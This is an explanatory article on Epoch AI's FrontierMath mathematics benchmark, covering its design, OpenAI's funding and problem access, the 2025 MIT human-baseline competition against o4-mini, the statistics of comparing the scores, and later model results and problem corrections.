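# Epoch AI's human-baseline competition on FrontierMath

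## What is FrontierMath, and why did its scores need a human comparison?

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred hard mathematics problems that the research institute Epoch AI uses to measure the mathematical ability of AI models. In March 2025, Epoch brought together about forty mathematicians and strong undergraduates at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, split them into eight teams, and gave every team the same 23 problems. Epoch wanted a human baseline, which is the score a specified group of people reaches on a benchmark under specified conditions. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports that OpenAI's model o4-mini scored slightly higher than the average team on the same problems, but lower than all the teams combined.

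A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and a model's score is the share it gets right. Models attempt the tasks under the same rules, so their scores can be used to rank them. But to judge how impressive a score of 20% is, readers need some idea of how hard the tasks are. They cannot judge FrontierMath's difficulty by reading the problems, because Epoch keeps nearly all of them secret.

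### How the benchmark works

By late 2024 the best models scored above 90% on the usual mathematics tests, so those tests could no longer distinguish between strong models. Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson (2024) announced a much harder test in *FrontierMath* on 8 November. More than 60 mathematicians had contributed to it. Every problem had to be new and unpublished, so that it would not be in any model's training data. Answers had to be in a form a computer could check, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression. The chance of guessing an answer without doing the mathematics had to be below 1%.

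Other mathematicians reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty. A second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20. That figure now looks low, because Epoch has since had to address errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*.

By February 2025, FrontierMath had 300 problems in three levels of difficulty. Tier 1 (roughly undergraduate level) makes up 20% of the problems, and Tier 2 (graduate level) and Tier 3 (research level) make up 40% each. Epoch published ten of the problems and kept the other 290 private. The difficulty labels are loose. Epoch AI's more recent *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the hardest Tier 3 problems as exploratory problems for an advanced graduate student and reserves "research-level" for Tier 4, a set of 50 harder problems that Epoch added in mid-2025.

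A model taking the test can reason at length and run Python code. Under the rules in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, it then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and earns one point if the answer is correct and none otherwise. The instructions ask the model to explain its reasoning, but the explanation doesn't affect the score, so a correct guess supported by a computer search earns the same point as a full proof.

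One of the public problems, reprinted in *Sample Problems in FrontierMath*, is to count the nonzero solutions of x³y + y³z + z³x = 0 over the finite field with 5¹⁸ elements, treating two solutions as the same if one is a multiple of the other. This field is a number system of nearly four trillion elements in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

Trying every candidate is hopeless, since there are about 10²⁵ of them. The way in is a theorem of André Weil. For a smooth curve of this degree, the number of points over the field with 5ⁿ elements is

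5ⁿ + 1 − (α₁ⁿ + α₂ⁿ + … + α₆ⁿ),

where the six complex numbers α stay the same for every n. A symmetry among the six means that the counts over the three smallest fields, with 5, 25 and 125 elements, fix them all. Those counts are 6, 26 and 126, exactly 5ⁿ + 1 each time, so the first, second and third powers of the α each sum to zero. The α must then be the six roots of T⁶ + 125 = 0. Each has −5⁹ as its eighteenth power, and the answer is 5¹⁸ + 1 + 6·5⁹ = 3,814,708,984,376.

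Nobody could guess that number. A solver who knows Weil's theorem can work it out in about a page, but without the theorem they wouldn't know how to begin. A computer shortens the work, since a few lines of code will count the points over the three small fields and the solver doesn't have to prove why the counts have those values.

### From 2% to 25% in six weeks

When FrontierMath launched, Epoch tested six leading models, including OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist who had looked at some of the research-level problems, thought that in the near term they could be solved only by an expert in the area, or by something like a graduate student in a related field working with an AI and algebra software.

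When OpenAI announced its o3 model on 20 December 2024, its research chief, Mark Chen, said on a livestream that o3 could get "over 25%" on FrontierMath in "aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning with a lot of computing used on each question. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* later pointed out that OpenAI's December results had also included a much lower score for o3. The higher score made the news. Six weeks later OpenAI released a smaller model, o3-mini. OpenAI (2025) reported that, at its high effort setting and when prompted to use a Python tool, o3-mini solved more than 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems. OpenAI called these numbers provisional.

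Epoch's own tests gave far lower scores. Epoch measured o3-mini on high effort at 11%, and o3 at about 10% when OpenAI released it to the public in April 2025. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI’s o3* that o4-mini did better than the larger o3, scoring between 15% and 19%.

Epoch offered several possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold (the software around a model that lets it run code and manage long tasks) or more computing per question. OpenAI had also used an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems, while Epoch used the 290 private ones. The different problems cannot explain the whole gap. If all 180 went into the larger set, a model that solved 32% of them and none of the others would still score about 20%, nearly twice Epoch's score for o3-mini. For o3, the model had changed too. Wenda Zhou of OpenAI said the company had optimised the released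 version for real-world use and speed, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the earlier version on its own benchmark, confirmed that the two were different models.

So a FrontierMath score depends on the model, its computing budget, the scaffold and the version of the test. Epoch also changed its own conditions in November 2025, when it raised the limit on how much text a model may process per problem tenfold because models kept reaching it. Newer models have since scored far higher than all those described here.

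### Who paid, and who could see the problems

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI, which announced the record, also commissioned the 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has all the problem statements and all the solutions except those to 50 problems, which Epoch held back so that it could test models on answers no developer had seen. Epoch may test any model and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

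None of this was public when the benchmark appeared. Epoch could not name OpenAI as the sponsor without its consent, which came only shortly before the o3 announcement. Many of the mathematicians who had written problems learned of the sponsor when the public did, or later. The online post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* collected the complaints, and by 21 January 2025 Fortune (2025) was writing of "a bit of a benchmarking scandal". Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch, replied under the post that Epoch had made a mistake and should have negotiated harder for openness. He added that OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train its models on the problems.

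Some people who replied to him thought that a ban on training did not address most of the concern. A developer who has the problems can run the test repeatedly, try out many small models and keep whatever raises the score, so the benchmark can steer the research even if the problems never enter the training data. Outsiders cannot tell how much OpenAI did this. The released o3's score of 10% fits badly with the cruder suspicion that OpenAI's models had memorised the solutions, since a model that had done so should have scored much higher. Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed the 25% was genuine but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model on problems OpenAI had not seen. That held-back set was still being developed.

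The arrangement continued with Tier 4, where OpenAI has access to 28 of the 48 private problems and Epoch holds back the other 20, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. It also matters for the human comparison, because the teams at MIT had not seen their problems before, while the model they were measured against came from OpenAI, which owned the problems.

### What does a percentage mean?

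David Matolcsi, a former silver medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students, would have been puzzled even by a clean score. His March 2025 critique began with a failed prediction. The day after o3 was announced, he had asked Glazer about it, and Glazer expected a model that scored 25% on FrontierMath to win an easy gold medal at the IMO. When o3-mini came out with an even higher reported score, Matolcsi could not get it to solve a single recent IMO problem. On a Hungarian monthly contest, it did about as well as the country's best eighth-grader. One contest problem asks whether a grasshopper can visit every positive integer exactly once while also making a jump of every positive integer length exactly once. The model got this wrong every time he tried it, though five Hungarian eighth- and ninth-graders had solved it the previous December.

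Matolcsi mostly blamed the answer format. He argued that school contests that ask for a number tend to reward accurate calculation and experience with similar problems, while contests that ask for proofs demand more ideas. He had helped select problems for numerical-answer contests and had found it surprisingly hard to make them creative. He suspected that a fair share of FrontierMath had the same weakness, despite efforts to avoid it. OpenAI's figures seemed to him to support this, since its model solved 32% of all the problems and 28% of the research-level ones. He guessed that the model matched neither a bright student nor a researcher, and that the two rates were close because a similar share of the problems in each tier needed few ideas.

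This was impossible to check because the problems were secret. Matolcsi wrote that if the next model scored 60%, he would not know whether it had advanced by one school grade or reached the level of a researcher. The public samples helped little because most require specialist knowledge. He had also found that a faulty definition made the first sample meaningless as printed. It had been online for four months, and apparently nobody had told its author about the error.

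A weakness in Matolcsi's case is that he gave the ordinary chat version of o3-mini a few tries per problem, while the 32% came from a set-up he did not have. Glazer replied that Epoch was fairly sure there was "no publicly accessible way" to get that performance from the model. Glazer had read the model's reasoning from the high-scoring run and found it extremely long, with the model often catching its own mistakes and backtracking. Epoch's tests had also shown o3-mini doing much better on Tier 1 than on the higher tiers, which weakens Matolcsi's argument from flat scores. Matolcsi accepted the point about longer reasoning but held to the rest of his case, and he still could not say what the 32% meant.

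Glazer largely agreed with him about secrecy. He wrote that the privacy rules made progress "less legible to the public", and that Epoch planned to work around them by publishing comments from the problems' authors on the models' reasoning and holding a competition at the end of the month "to establish a sort of human baseline". He was not sure the privacy was worth the trouble, and raised the possibility of collecting 30 new problems at a time, testing every model on them at once and then publishing them all.

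A human baseline answers part of Matolcsi's complaint, because readers who cannot see the problems can at least learn how many of them capable people solve in an afternoon. It does not address the objection to numerical answers, because the teams also gave numerical answers and nobody graded their proofs.

### The meeting in Berkeley

Epoch held another gathering of mathematicians in Berkeley, California, on 17 and 18 May 2025, two months after the competition, and the press coverage makes the two events easy to confuse. Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI* describes the May gathering as a "showdown" between thirty mathematicians and o4-mini. Live Science reprinted the article as *AI outsmarted 30 of the world's top mathematicians at secret meeting*.

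The thirty mathematicians were there to write Tier 4. "Our task was to invent problems", recalls He (2026), one of the participants, in *Calabi-Yau at 50*. Each problem had to be one that a professional would work on or give to a strong postdoctoral researcher, and its answer had to be a single exact number of about 20 digits or more. The participants worked in groups of six and looked for problems that they could solve but o4-mini could not. An author earned $7,500 for a problem the model could not solve. By the end of the weekend, the groups had ten such problems.

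The meeting could not produce a human score, because participants did not take a common test and the mathematicians who wrote the problems had to be able to solve them. Scientific American did not report how many problems the model got right. Still, its performance surprised participants. Ken Ono, a number theorist who helped to lead the meeting and also worked as a consultant for Epoch, gave o4-mini what he considered a good PhD-level question, and it reached a correct solution in about ten minutes. He told the magazine that such models were "in some ways" already ahead of most of the best graduate students. Ono and Yang-Hui He also worried that people would trust the model's answers too readily because they sounded so confident.

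## How was the competition run, and what did it find?

The competition that Glazer had promised took place at MIT in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025. In its announcement, *FrontierMath competition*, Epoch AI invited mathematicians to sign up and set the working time at four and a half hours, from 12:30 to 5 pm. It warned that it might have to choose among the applicants.

### The teams and the rules

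Applicants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, such as through a PhD or, for undergraduates, a very strong competition record. Epoch chose about forty and split them into eight teams of four or five, each with at least one subject-matter expert. The standard for expertise was fairly low, so a PhD student in topology who named it as their preferred area could count as the team's topology expert.

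Epoch AI would have liked some teams made up only of experts, but most had about as many undergraduates as experts. The participants came mostly from the Boston area, which has few specialists in analysis, the branch of mathematics that grew out of calculus. The test had advanced problems in four fields, and no team had an expert in all four.

Because the teams mixed experts and undergraduates, their scores cannot show which group did better. *Soohak* (2026), which introduced a later benchmark of difficult mathematics, allowed comparison between backgrounds by giving the same 79 problems to five different teams, ranging from IMO medallists to published researchers. The best single team consisted of mathematics majors with IMO experience.

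At MIT, participants could use their laptops to search the internet and write code in any language. They could not use generative AI or contact anyone outside their team. Epoch guaranteed everyone $150 and offered prizes of $1,000, $800 and $400 for the top three places. The announced prize pool was $10,000, which roughly matches those amounts only if every member of a winning team received the full prize. The grantmaking organisation Open Philanthropy paid for the competition, and OpenAI had paid for the problems.

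A team that worked through all 23 problems together would have had less than 12 minutes for each. If its members split up, they would have had between 47 and 59 minutes of one person's time per problem. Participants who answered a survey afterwards had spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem, while o4-mini takes between 5 and 20 minutes per problem. Epoch thought it very possible that people would do substantially better with more time. Giving both sides the same number of minutes would still not have made the contest even. *Soohak* points out that people work against a clock while models work within a budget of tokens (the small pieces of text they read and write), and that the two limits are not directly comparable.

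### Choosing the problems

Epoch AI wanted to compare reasoning, so it picked 23 problems that needed little background or suited the participants' own specialities. FrontierMath ranges from number theory to differential geometry, and no one person knows the frontier of all these fields, whereas a language model has some knowledge of nearly everything. A random draw would have largely tested which fields a team knew.

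Seven of the problems were "general", meaning a bright undergraduate could attempt them. The other sixteen were "advanced" and came from topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory. Epoch had planned an eighth general problem but removed it because one of the participants had written it.

Epoch acknowledged that this selection helped the human side. It added that, for anyone less interested in reasoning alone, it is "very likely that AIs are already superhuman on the full FrontierMath". The competition did not test that claim, but it is plausible, since on the full benchmark a team of four or five people from Boston would have met many problems in fields that none of them had studied.

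In another respect, the selection made the test harder for everyone. All the advanced problems came from Tier 3, so that tier made up 70% of the competition, compared with 40% of the full benchmark. Tier 2's share fell from 40% to 13%. The teams faced four problems from Tier 1, three from Tier 2 and sixteen from Tier 3.

### The results

The teams generally solved three to six of the 23 problems (13% to 26%), and the average team score was 19%. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium effort setting and with one attempt per problem, solved five (22%), so at least one team beat it. Together, the eight teams solved eight different problems, a pooled score of 35%.

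OpenAI released o4-mini on 16 April 2025, more than two weeks after the human teams competed. Epoch later ran the model on the same problems, when o4-mini-medium had the best FrontierMath score of any AI system.

Some of the problems were easier than the rest for both people and models. o4-mini solved five of the 23 problems, all of them among the eight that at least one team solved. If its successes had fallen at random, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 600. In Epoch's preliminary tests, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro also scored 22%, and it solved the same five problems as o4-mini.

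The teams' correct answers were similarly concentrated. The eight teams averaged 19%, which works out at 35 correct answers, all to the same eight problems. Four or five teams solved a typical problem among those eight, and no team solved any of the other fifteen.

Which problems did the model miss? Epoch also published reweighted scores, in which each tier counts as much as it does in the full benchmark: about 37% for the model and 52% for the pooled teams. Given the number of problems in each tier, and the fact that the model solved nothing the teams had not, only one set of results fits both figures:

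| Tier | Problems | Solved by o4-mini-medium | Solved by at least one team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1 (roughly undergraduate) | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Tier 2 (graduate) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Tier 3 (research) | 16 | 2 | 2 |
| All | 23 | 5 | 8 |

For the model, for instance, the sum is 0.2 × 1/4 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/16, or 36.7%.

The pooled teams' whole advantage thus came from Tier 1. The model solved every Tier 2 and Tier 3 problem that any team solved, but failed on three of the four Tier 1 problems, which were supposed to be the easiest. Four problems are too few to establish a weakness in undergraduate mathematics, and in Epoch's own tests the related model o3-mini had done much better on Tier 1 than on the higher tiers. But the split fits Matolcsi's suspicion that a problem's tier is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a model.

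Epoch also rates problems by the background knowledge they require, and the results match this rating more closely. Eight of the 23 problems required undergraduate knowledge or less. The model and the average team each solved around half of these, and the teams combined solved six. Of the other fifteen, the model solved about one and the teams combined solved two.

### What the points rewarded

Teams competed on points, but the published percentages are shares of problems solved. A correct answer earned one point on a general problem and two on an advanced problem. A team also earned a point for each of the five categories (general and the four advanced fields) in which it solved at least one problem. The maximum was 44 points.

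Epoch designed the system this way so that teams would not spend the whole afternoon on the general problems. A team's first correct answer in topology was worth three points, while each general problem after the first was worth one. A team that solved only six general problems would have finished with seven points and a score of 26%. The model solved three general and two advanced problems, which gave it a score of 22% but would have earned it nine or ten points. It would therefore have ranked above that team on points but below it on problems solved.

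The incentive to work on advanced problems probably lowered the average team's score. No team solved fourteen of the sixteen advanced problems, and time spent on those could have gone to the general problems, six of which at least one team solved. The average team solved between four and five problems in total, so it must have left some of those six unsolved. One more general problem per team would have raised the average to 23%, just above the model's score. The model did not face this trade-off, because it attempted every problem and gained nothing by favouring the advanced ones.

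The effect on the pooled score is smaller and could be in either direction. There was only one general problem that no team had solved, and without the extra points the teams might not have solved the two advanced ones.

### How the result was published

Epoch AI published the results in its newsletter, *Gradient Updates*, under the heading "How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?" The article's web address retains another title, "Is AI already superhuman on FrontierMath?", and Epoch AI used similar wording for it in a digest that June. Opinions in the article, including an estimate that the most informative human baseline lies between 30% and 50%, are in the first person. Epoch AI states on the newsletter's home page that posts give their authors' views, which the organisation as a whole does not necessarily endorse.

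The teams together solved three more problems than o4-mini, but on 26 May 2025 TLDR of AI news (2025) reported that the model had done better than the teams in aggregate, as well as better than the average team.

### How much can 23 problems show?

Each problem is worth 4.3 percentage points, so o4-mini's three-point lead over the average team is less than one problem. If it had gotten one more problem wrong, it would have scored 17%, below the team average. Epoch AI called the two results "roughly on par" for a sample of this size.

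The model solved five of the 23 problems. If those problems were a random sample from a very large collection of similar ones, the 95% confidence interval for the share of the whole collection the model would solve would run from about 10% to 42% (by Wilson's method, a standard one for small samples). Both the average-team score and the pooled score lie well inside that range.

The interval somewhat overstates the doubt about who did better, because the teams and the model faced the same problems, and an unusually hard selection would have hurt both. Comparing them problem by problem removes that source of luck, but the model and the pooled teams had different results on only three problems, all solved by the teams. If each side had been equally likely to be the one that solved each of these problems, one side would still have solved all three a quarter of the time. So even the larger gap,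 between 22% and 35%, is weak evidence about how the two would compare on new problems.

With more problems, each answer would have affected the score less. On a test the size of *Soohak*'s, with 79 problems, one answer moves the score by only 1.3 points. A larger sample would still not have corrected for Epoch choosing problems to suit the participants. The interval from 10% to 42% accounts for chance in a random draw, but not for deliberate selection.

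## What is the human baseline, and was the model above it?

The model o4-mini-medium scored 22%, above the average team's 19% but below the pooled human score of 35%, so whether it beat the human baseline depends on how the baseline is defined. Epoch AI adopted neither human score as the baseline. It estimated human performance at around 20–30% on the 23 problems and 30–50% on FrontierMath as a whole.

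### Between the average team and all eight

The average-team score is probably too low, because no team had experts in all four advanced fields. A team's failures in a field where it had no specialist are weak evidence of how a team with experts in all four would have done.

Pooling gets round this, since the team with the strongest topologist can supply the topology answers. But it also gives people extra chances, because a problem within reach of every team gets eight separate attempts and needs only one success. Pass@k is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. Epoch AI compared the pooled score to "something like a pass@8", whereas the model's 22% was a pass@1. Epoch therefore treated 19% and 35% as bounds and chose 20–30% by judgement.

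The results give some support to the top of that range. All eight teams together solved only two of the sixteen advanced problems. Judging by the experts who took part, a full set of experts would have added at most those two problems to the average team's total, raising it from 4.4 to 6.4, a score of 28%. The model's 22% falls in the lower part of Epoch's range, so it was roughly level with a well-staffed team or a little behind one.

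### How much do eight attempts add?

If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, all eight would fail on about 19% of problems (0.81⁸), and the pooled score would be about 81%. The actual pooled score was 35% because the teams mostly solved the same problems, so adding more teams of the same kind would not have helped much.

Models behave similarly when run repeatedly. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) reports 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5, at medium effort, on the 290 private problems. The model solved 29% of them in one try, 43% within eight and 46% within thirty-two. If each try had an independent 29% chance of solving each problem, eight tries would have solved 94%. Going from one try to two added 5.4 percentage points, but going from sixteen to thirty-two added only 1.5, and Epoch guessed that the curve would level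 off below 50%. As a check, it gave the model 100 more tries at each of ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved, and the model solved none. Faulty problems may explain part of this ceiling, since Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems at the time but later found far more.

Eight tries instead of one added 14 points to GPT-5's score and 18 points to that of ChatGPT Agent, another OpenAI system, which went from 27% to 45%. At MIT, counting eight teams instead of one added 16 points to the human score, which went from 19% to 35%. All runs of a model share the same training, so a gain of this size can arise without any difference in expertise. Much of the human gain may also come from the extra attempts.

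The fairest comparison with the pooled score would have given o4-mini-medium eight attempts as well, but Epoch reported only one. In Epoch's later work, twenty runs of o4-mini together solved 33% of the full benchmark, compared with 19% for a single run at medium effort. A similar gain on the competition problems would have brought the model to about 36%, level with the pooled teams.

A pooled score also assumes that somebody can pick out the right answer. Eight teams with conflicting answers and no answer key would have to vote or debate. A vote might often have worked at MIT, where four or five teams got a typical one of the eight solved problems right, but it would have failed on any problem that only one team got right. The same applies to a model's pass@8. Epoch AI recommends the single-run score for anyone who wants to use a model on problems like these.

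Baselines of this kind are nevertheless in use. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, has at least two human experts attempt each task and takes the best attempt as the expert baseline. Recruiting more people raises such a baseline, so a best-of-two and a best-of-eight are different standards even when the people are equally good.

### From 23 problems to the full benchmark

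Epoch AI's reweighted scores correct for the competition's heavy share of Tier 3 problems by weighting the share solved in each tier:

reweighted score = 0.2 × Tier 1 + 0.4 × Tier 2 + 0.4 × Tier 3.

For the pooled teams, that gives 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 2/3 + 0.4 × 2/16, or 52%.

| | On the 23 problems | Reweighted | Measured on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | about 30% | – |
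| All teams pooled | 35% | 52% | – |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | about 37% | 19% |

The reweighted scores depend heavily on the three Tier 2 problems, which now carry 40% of the weight. Each is worth 13 points, compared with 5 for a Tier 1 problem and 2.5 for a Tier 3 problem. Together, the teams solved two of the three. Solving the third would have raised their pooled score to 65%, and solving only one would have lowered it to 38%. The average team scored 19% before reweighting and 30% after, which is possible only if it solved between about 1 and 1.6 of the Tier 2 problems. Those problems therefore supplied roughly half of its reweighted score or more.

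Epoch had also run the model on the full benchmark, which gives a check on the reweighting method. The model scored 19%, about half of the 37% that reweighting predicts. Epoch suspected that the competition's Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems were easier than others in the same tiers, which is likely, since it had picked them to need little background. Chance may also explain much of the gap, because one fewer success in Tier 2 would have lowered the model's reweighted score to 23%. Epoch was "not sure that this method of doing the adjustment is really any good".

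It still gave an estimate of 30–50%, which is close to the two reweighted human scores, 30% and 52%. If reweighting inflated the teams' scores as much as the model's, the corrected figures would be roughly 15% and 27%. The teams' true scores might be even lower, because the full benchmark has many problems in fields that none of them had studied, which would hurt them more than a model with broad knowledge. So 30–50% seems too high for what the same teams would have scored on all of FrontierMath under the same conditions. It is more defensible as a guess for better-staffed teams with more time, and a baseline that is too high at least makes it harder to declare a model superhuman too early.

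Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) described a similar problem in *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, which examined claims that language models had overtaken people on SuperGLUE, a popular set of language tests. On most SuperGLUE tasks, people had answered only a sample of the questions (3% in one case), while the models had answered all of them. Epoch avoided this when it compared 22% with 19%, because both sides had the same 23 problems. But the problem affects any comparison between a model's score on the full benchmark and the 30–50% range, which is based on people's answers to about 8% of the benchmark.

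### More time for people, or for the model

The human teams had 270 minutes for the whole test and spent only about 40 minutes on even a favourite problem. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right field several hours, and the hardest take days. Even at two hours each, the sixteen advanced problems would have needed 32 hours of specialist work, but a team of four or five had only 18 to 22.5 person-hours in total. The teams' low score on Tier 3 is therefore partly due to the time limit.

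Epoch AI thought more time would have helped the teams more than the model. It pointed to work on machine-learning tasks in which AI performance levelled off while people kept improving. In a well-known result of this kind, people gained more from extra hours than the AI agents of the time did on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks from METR, which measures what AI agents can do.

Agents have improved a lot since, but the difference has not disappeared. *When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) compares recent agents with past contestants in programming contests that last 10 to 14 days and have no known best solution. In the one contest where it compares both on the same time scale, the agents improved quickly but levelled off within runs of up to three days, while the ten best people kept improving and eventually overtook them. The paper studies only top contestants,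 which probably favours people who improved late. The contests also score each submission, so contestants can try to raise their scores gradually, whereas a FrontierMath answer is either right or wrong.

Other results depend on the agent and the task. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test on AI research problems, agents' gains typically levelled off after about nine hours. *OWE-Bench* (2026) includes an aircraft engineering task on which Claude Opus 5.5 gained 10.8 points when its time limit rose from eight to sixteen hours. GLM-5.3 worked the same hours and scored the same under both limits.

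In the most relevant study, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models 12 FrontierMath problems and raised the token limit from one million to ten million. Scores rose by about 12 points on average, but the gains varied widely between models. The two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off earlier than most of the newer ones. Each run could include many submissions and needed only one to be correct, so some of these gains would not carry over to a test that allows a single answer.

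McFadyen and colleagues compare testing a model on a single tight token budget to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. In Epoch's experiment, the teams had limited time, and o4-mini was also constrained, because Epoch's token limits in early 2025 were a tenth of its later ones. But o4-mini is older than both of the models whose scores stopped rising early as the budget grew, so it would probably have gained less from a larger budget than the teams would have from a few more days.

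### How the design measures up

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, draws repeatedly on a 2025 paper on human baselines by Kevin Wei and colleagues. *STREAM*'s rules for human baselines apply just as well to mathematics. Under these rules, evaluators should report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, how much time and which tools they had, and what motivated them to do well. Evaluators should also report the uncertainty in the human score and any differences between the human and AI tests.

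Epoch met most of the reporting standard. It described the participants, prizes and rules, and disclosed the shortage of specialists in analysis and the unusual mix of tiers. It gave the range of team scores but no confidence interval. The standard calls for the time spent on a typical problem, but Epoch gave the time spent on a favourite one.

The small size of the experiment is a more serious weakness. Following Wei and colleagues, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends a power calculation, an advance estimate of how many participants a study needs to detect a difference of a given size. Eight teams and 23 problems were too few to distinguish 19% from 22%. The standard also says evaluators should decide before a test which scores will count as evidence of what. Epoch derived its ranges of 20–30% and 30–50% from the results, after it knew the model's score. There is no sign that it chose them to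 favour either side, but a different and equally reasonable choice would have changed the verdict. Epoch did publish a spreadsheet of the results. Declerck and colleagues had asked for this kind of openness because it allows readers to recalculate human performance by whatever measure they prefer.

The teams and the model worked on the same problems, but under different conditions. Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, advise researchers to match the tasks and to allow for differences such as fatigue, which affects people but not algorithms. The teams spent an afternoon on hard mathematics, which is tiring. They could also search the web, while Epoch's usual set-up gives a model Python but no web search. Search can help on FrontierMath because some problems require adapting obscure results. In Epoch AI's comparison of October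 2025, ChatGPT Agent was the only model that could search, and it solved 14 problems that no other model had solved, about 5% of the benchmark. At MIT, solving one more problem would have put o4-mini-medium level with the top of the teams' range.

### What "superhuman" could mean here

Epoch AI concluded that AIs were not yet "unambiguously superhuman" on FrontierMath. The model o4-mini-medium narrowly beat the average team, so it was superhuman by that standard, but it did not beat the best team or all the teams combined.

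The last two standards depend on how many teams enter. With eighty teams instead of eight, the best score would probably have been higher and the pooled score could not have been lower, but the average would not have tended to rise. In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the percentage of people in a sample that a system outperforms, which also doesn't tend to rise as the sample grows. They consider a stricter test that requires the system to match the best person in the sample, but note that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify.

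One proposed baseline would sample adults with at least a secondary education, chosen to represent the population. Few of them could solve any FrontierMath problem, so by that standard o4-mini was presumably superhuman at this kind of mathematics when it was released. The MIT teams were a far stronger comparison group, so claiming that a model beat "humans" means little without specifying which humans.

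Mathematics has no equivalent of Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion who played IBM's Deep Blue, because nobody is an expert in all its fields. One person would have to solve about 55 of the 290 private problems to match o4-mini-medium's 19% on the full benchmark. Epoch thought AIs were very likely ahead already if this breadth of knowledge counts, and that is hard to dispute within any ordinary time limit. A good mathematician given several years might still do better.

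At the other extreme, mathematicians as a whole can solve practically all of FrontierMath, because mathematicians wrote the problems and supplied the answers. A model can match that record but cannot beat it unless it corrects the answer key. By December 2026, djbinder was using "superhuman" in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) to mean able to find solutions to open problems, an ability that a test based on known answers cannot measure.

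## Have AI systems passed the human baseline since?

Epoch AI's article on the competition ended with its author's forecast that, if the human baseline was around 30–50%, AI systems would likely "unambiguously exceed this threshold by the end of the year". But the best models of 2025 scored about 40% on Tiers 1–3, which is inside that range, and no model scored above 50% until April 2026. Two months later, Epoch released a corrected benchmark after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Most of the earlier AI scores were probably too low, and the human scores may have been too.

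### Scores on the original problems

The table gives the best scores on version 1, the benchmark as it stood before the correction of 12 June 2026.

| Date | Model | Tiers 1–3, version 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Spring 2025 | o4-mini-medium | 19% |
| October 2025 | GPT-5 (medium effort); Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | 29% |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | about 40% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% |
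| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 52% |

The figure for GPT-5.2 is OpenAI's own. Epoch measured o4-mini, GPT-5, both Gemini models and GPT-5.4 Pro.

Models passed the bottom of the range in November 2025. As of 17 October, the best single run Epoch AI had seen scored 29%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro then scored 38%, with a standard error of three points, even though Epoch AI counted ten of the 290 problems as wrong because of technical failures.

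AI systems first reached the top of the human baseline range, 50%, in spring. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50%. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 52%, which is about six more problems. The standard error on a test of 290 problems is around three percentage points, so neither score is clearly above 50%.

The range was probably too high for the MIT teams, though. If they would have scored between 15% and 27% on the full benchmark, as o4-mini's results on both sets of problems suggest, GPT-5 had already passed them by October 2025. GPT-5 also had a higher token limit than o4-mini. It scored 25% under Epoch's old limit and 29% under one ten times as large.

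OpenAI owns the problems and made most of the models in the table. To check whether this had given its models an advantage, Epoch compared GPT-5.4 Pro's results on problems whose solutions OpenAI has with its results on problems whose solutions Epoch holds back. The model solved 52% of the first group and 42% of the 53 problems in the second. On Tier 4, it did better on the held-back problems, solving 55% of them and 25% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant.

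### Errors in 42% of the problems

Epoch estimated at launch that 7% of the problems were faulty, and in October 2025 it used a cautious figure of 10%. A problem can be faulty because its wording is fatally ambiguous, its answer key is wrong, or the script that checks answers rejects correct ones.

Two errors came up in January 2026, when Epoch was testing GPT-5.2 Pro on Tier 4. One was in the grading, so Epoch regraded the models' existing answers, and five versions of OpenAI's models gained credit. The other was in a problem statement, which Epoch had to fix before running the stronger models again. Epoch also found a wording mistake in a public sample problem. Several models had correctly answered the problem as printed, which was not the one its author intended.

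On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that it believed most of the flags were valid. After a human review, it released version 2 on 12 June. Epoch AI said it had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 of the original 350. The faulty problems made up 43% of Tiers 1–3 and 38% of Tier 4.

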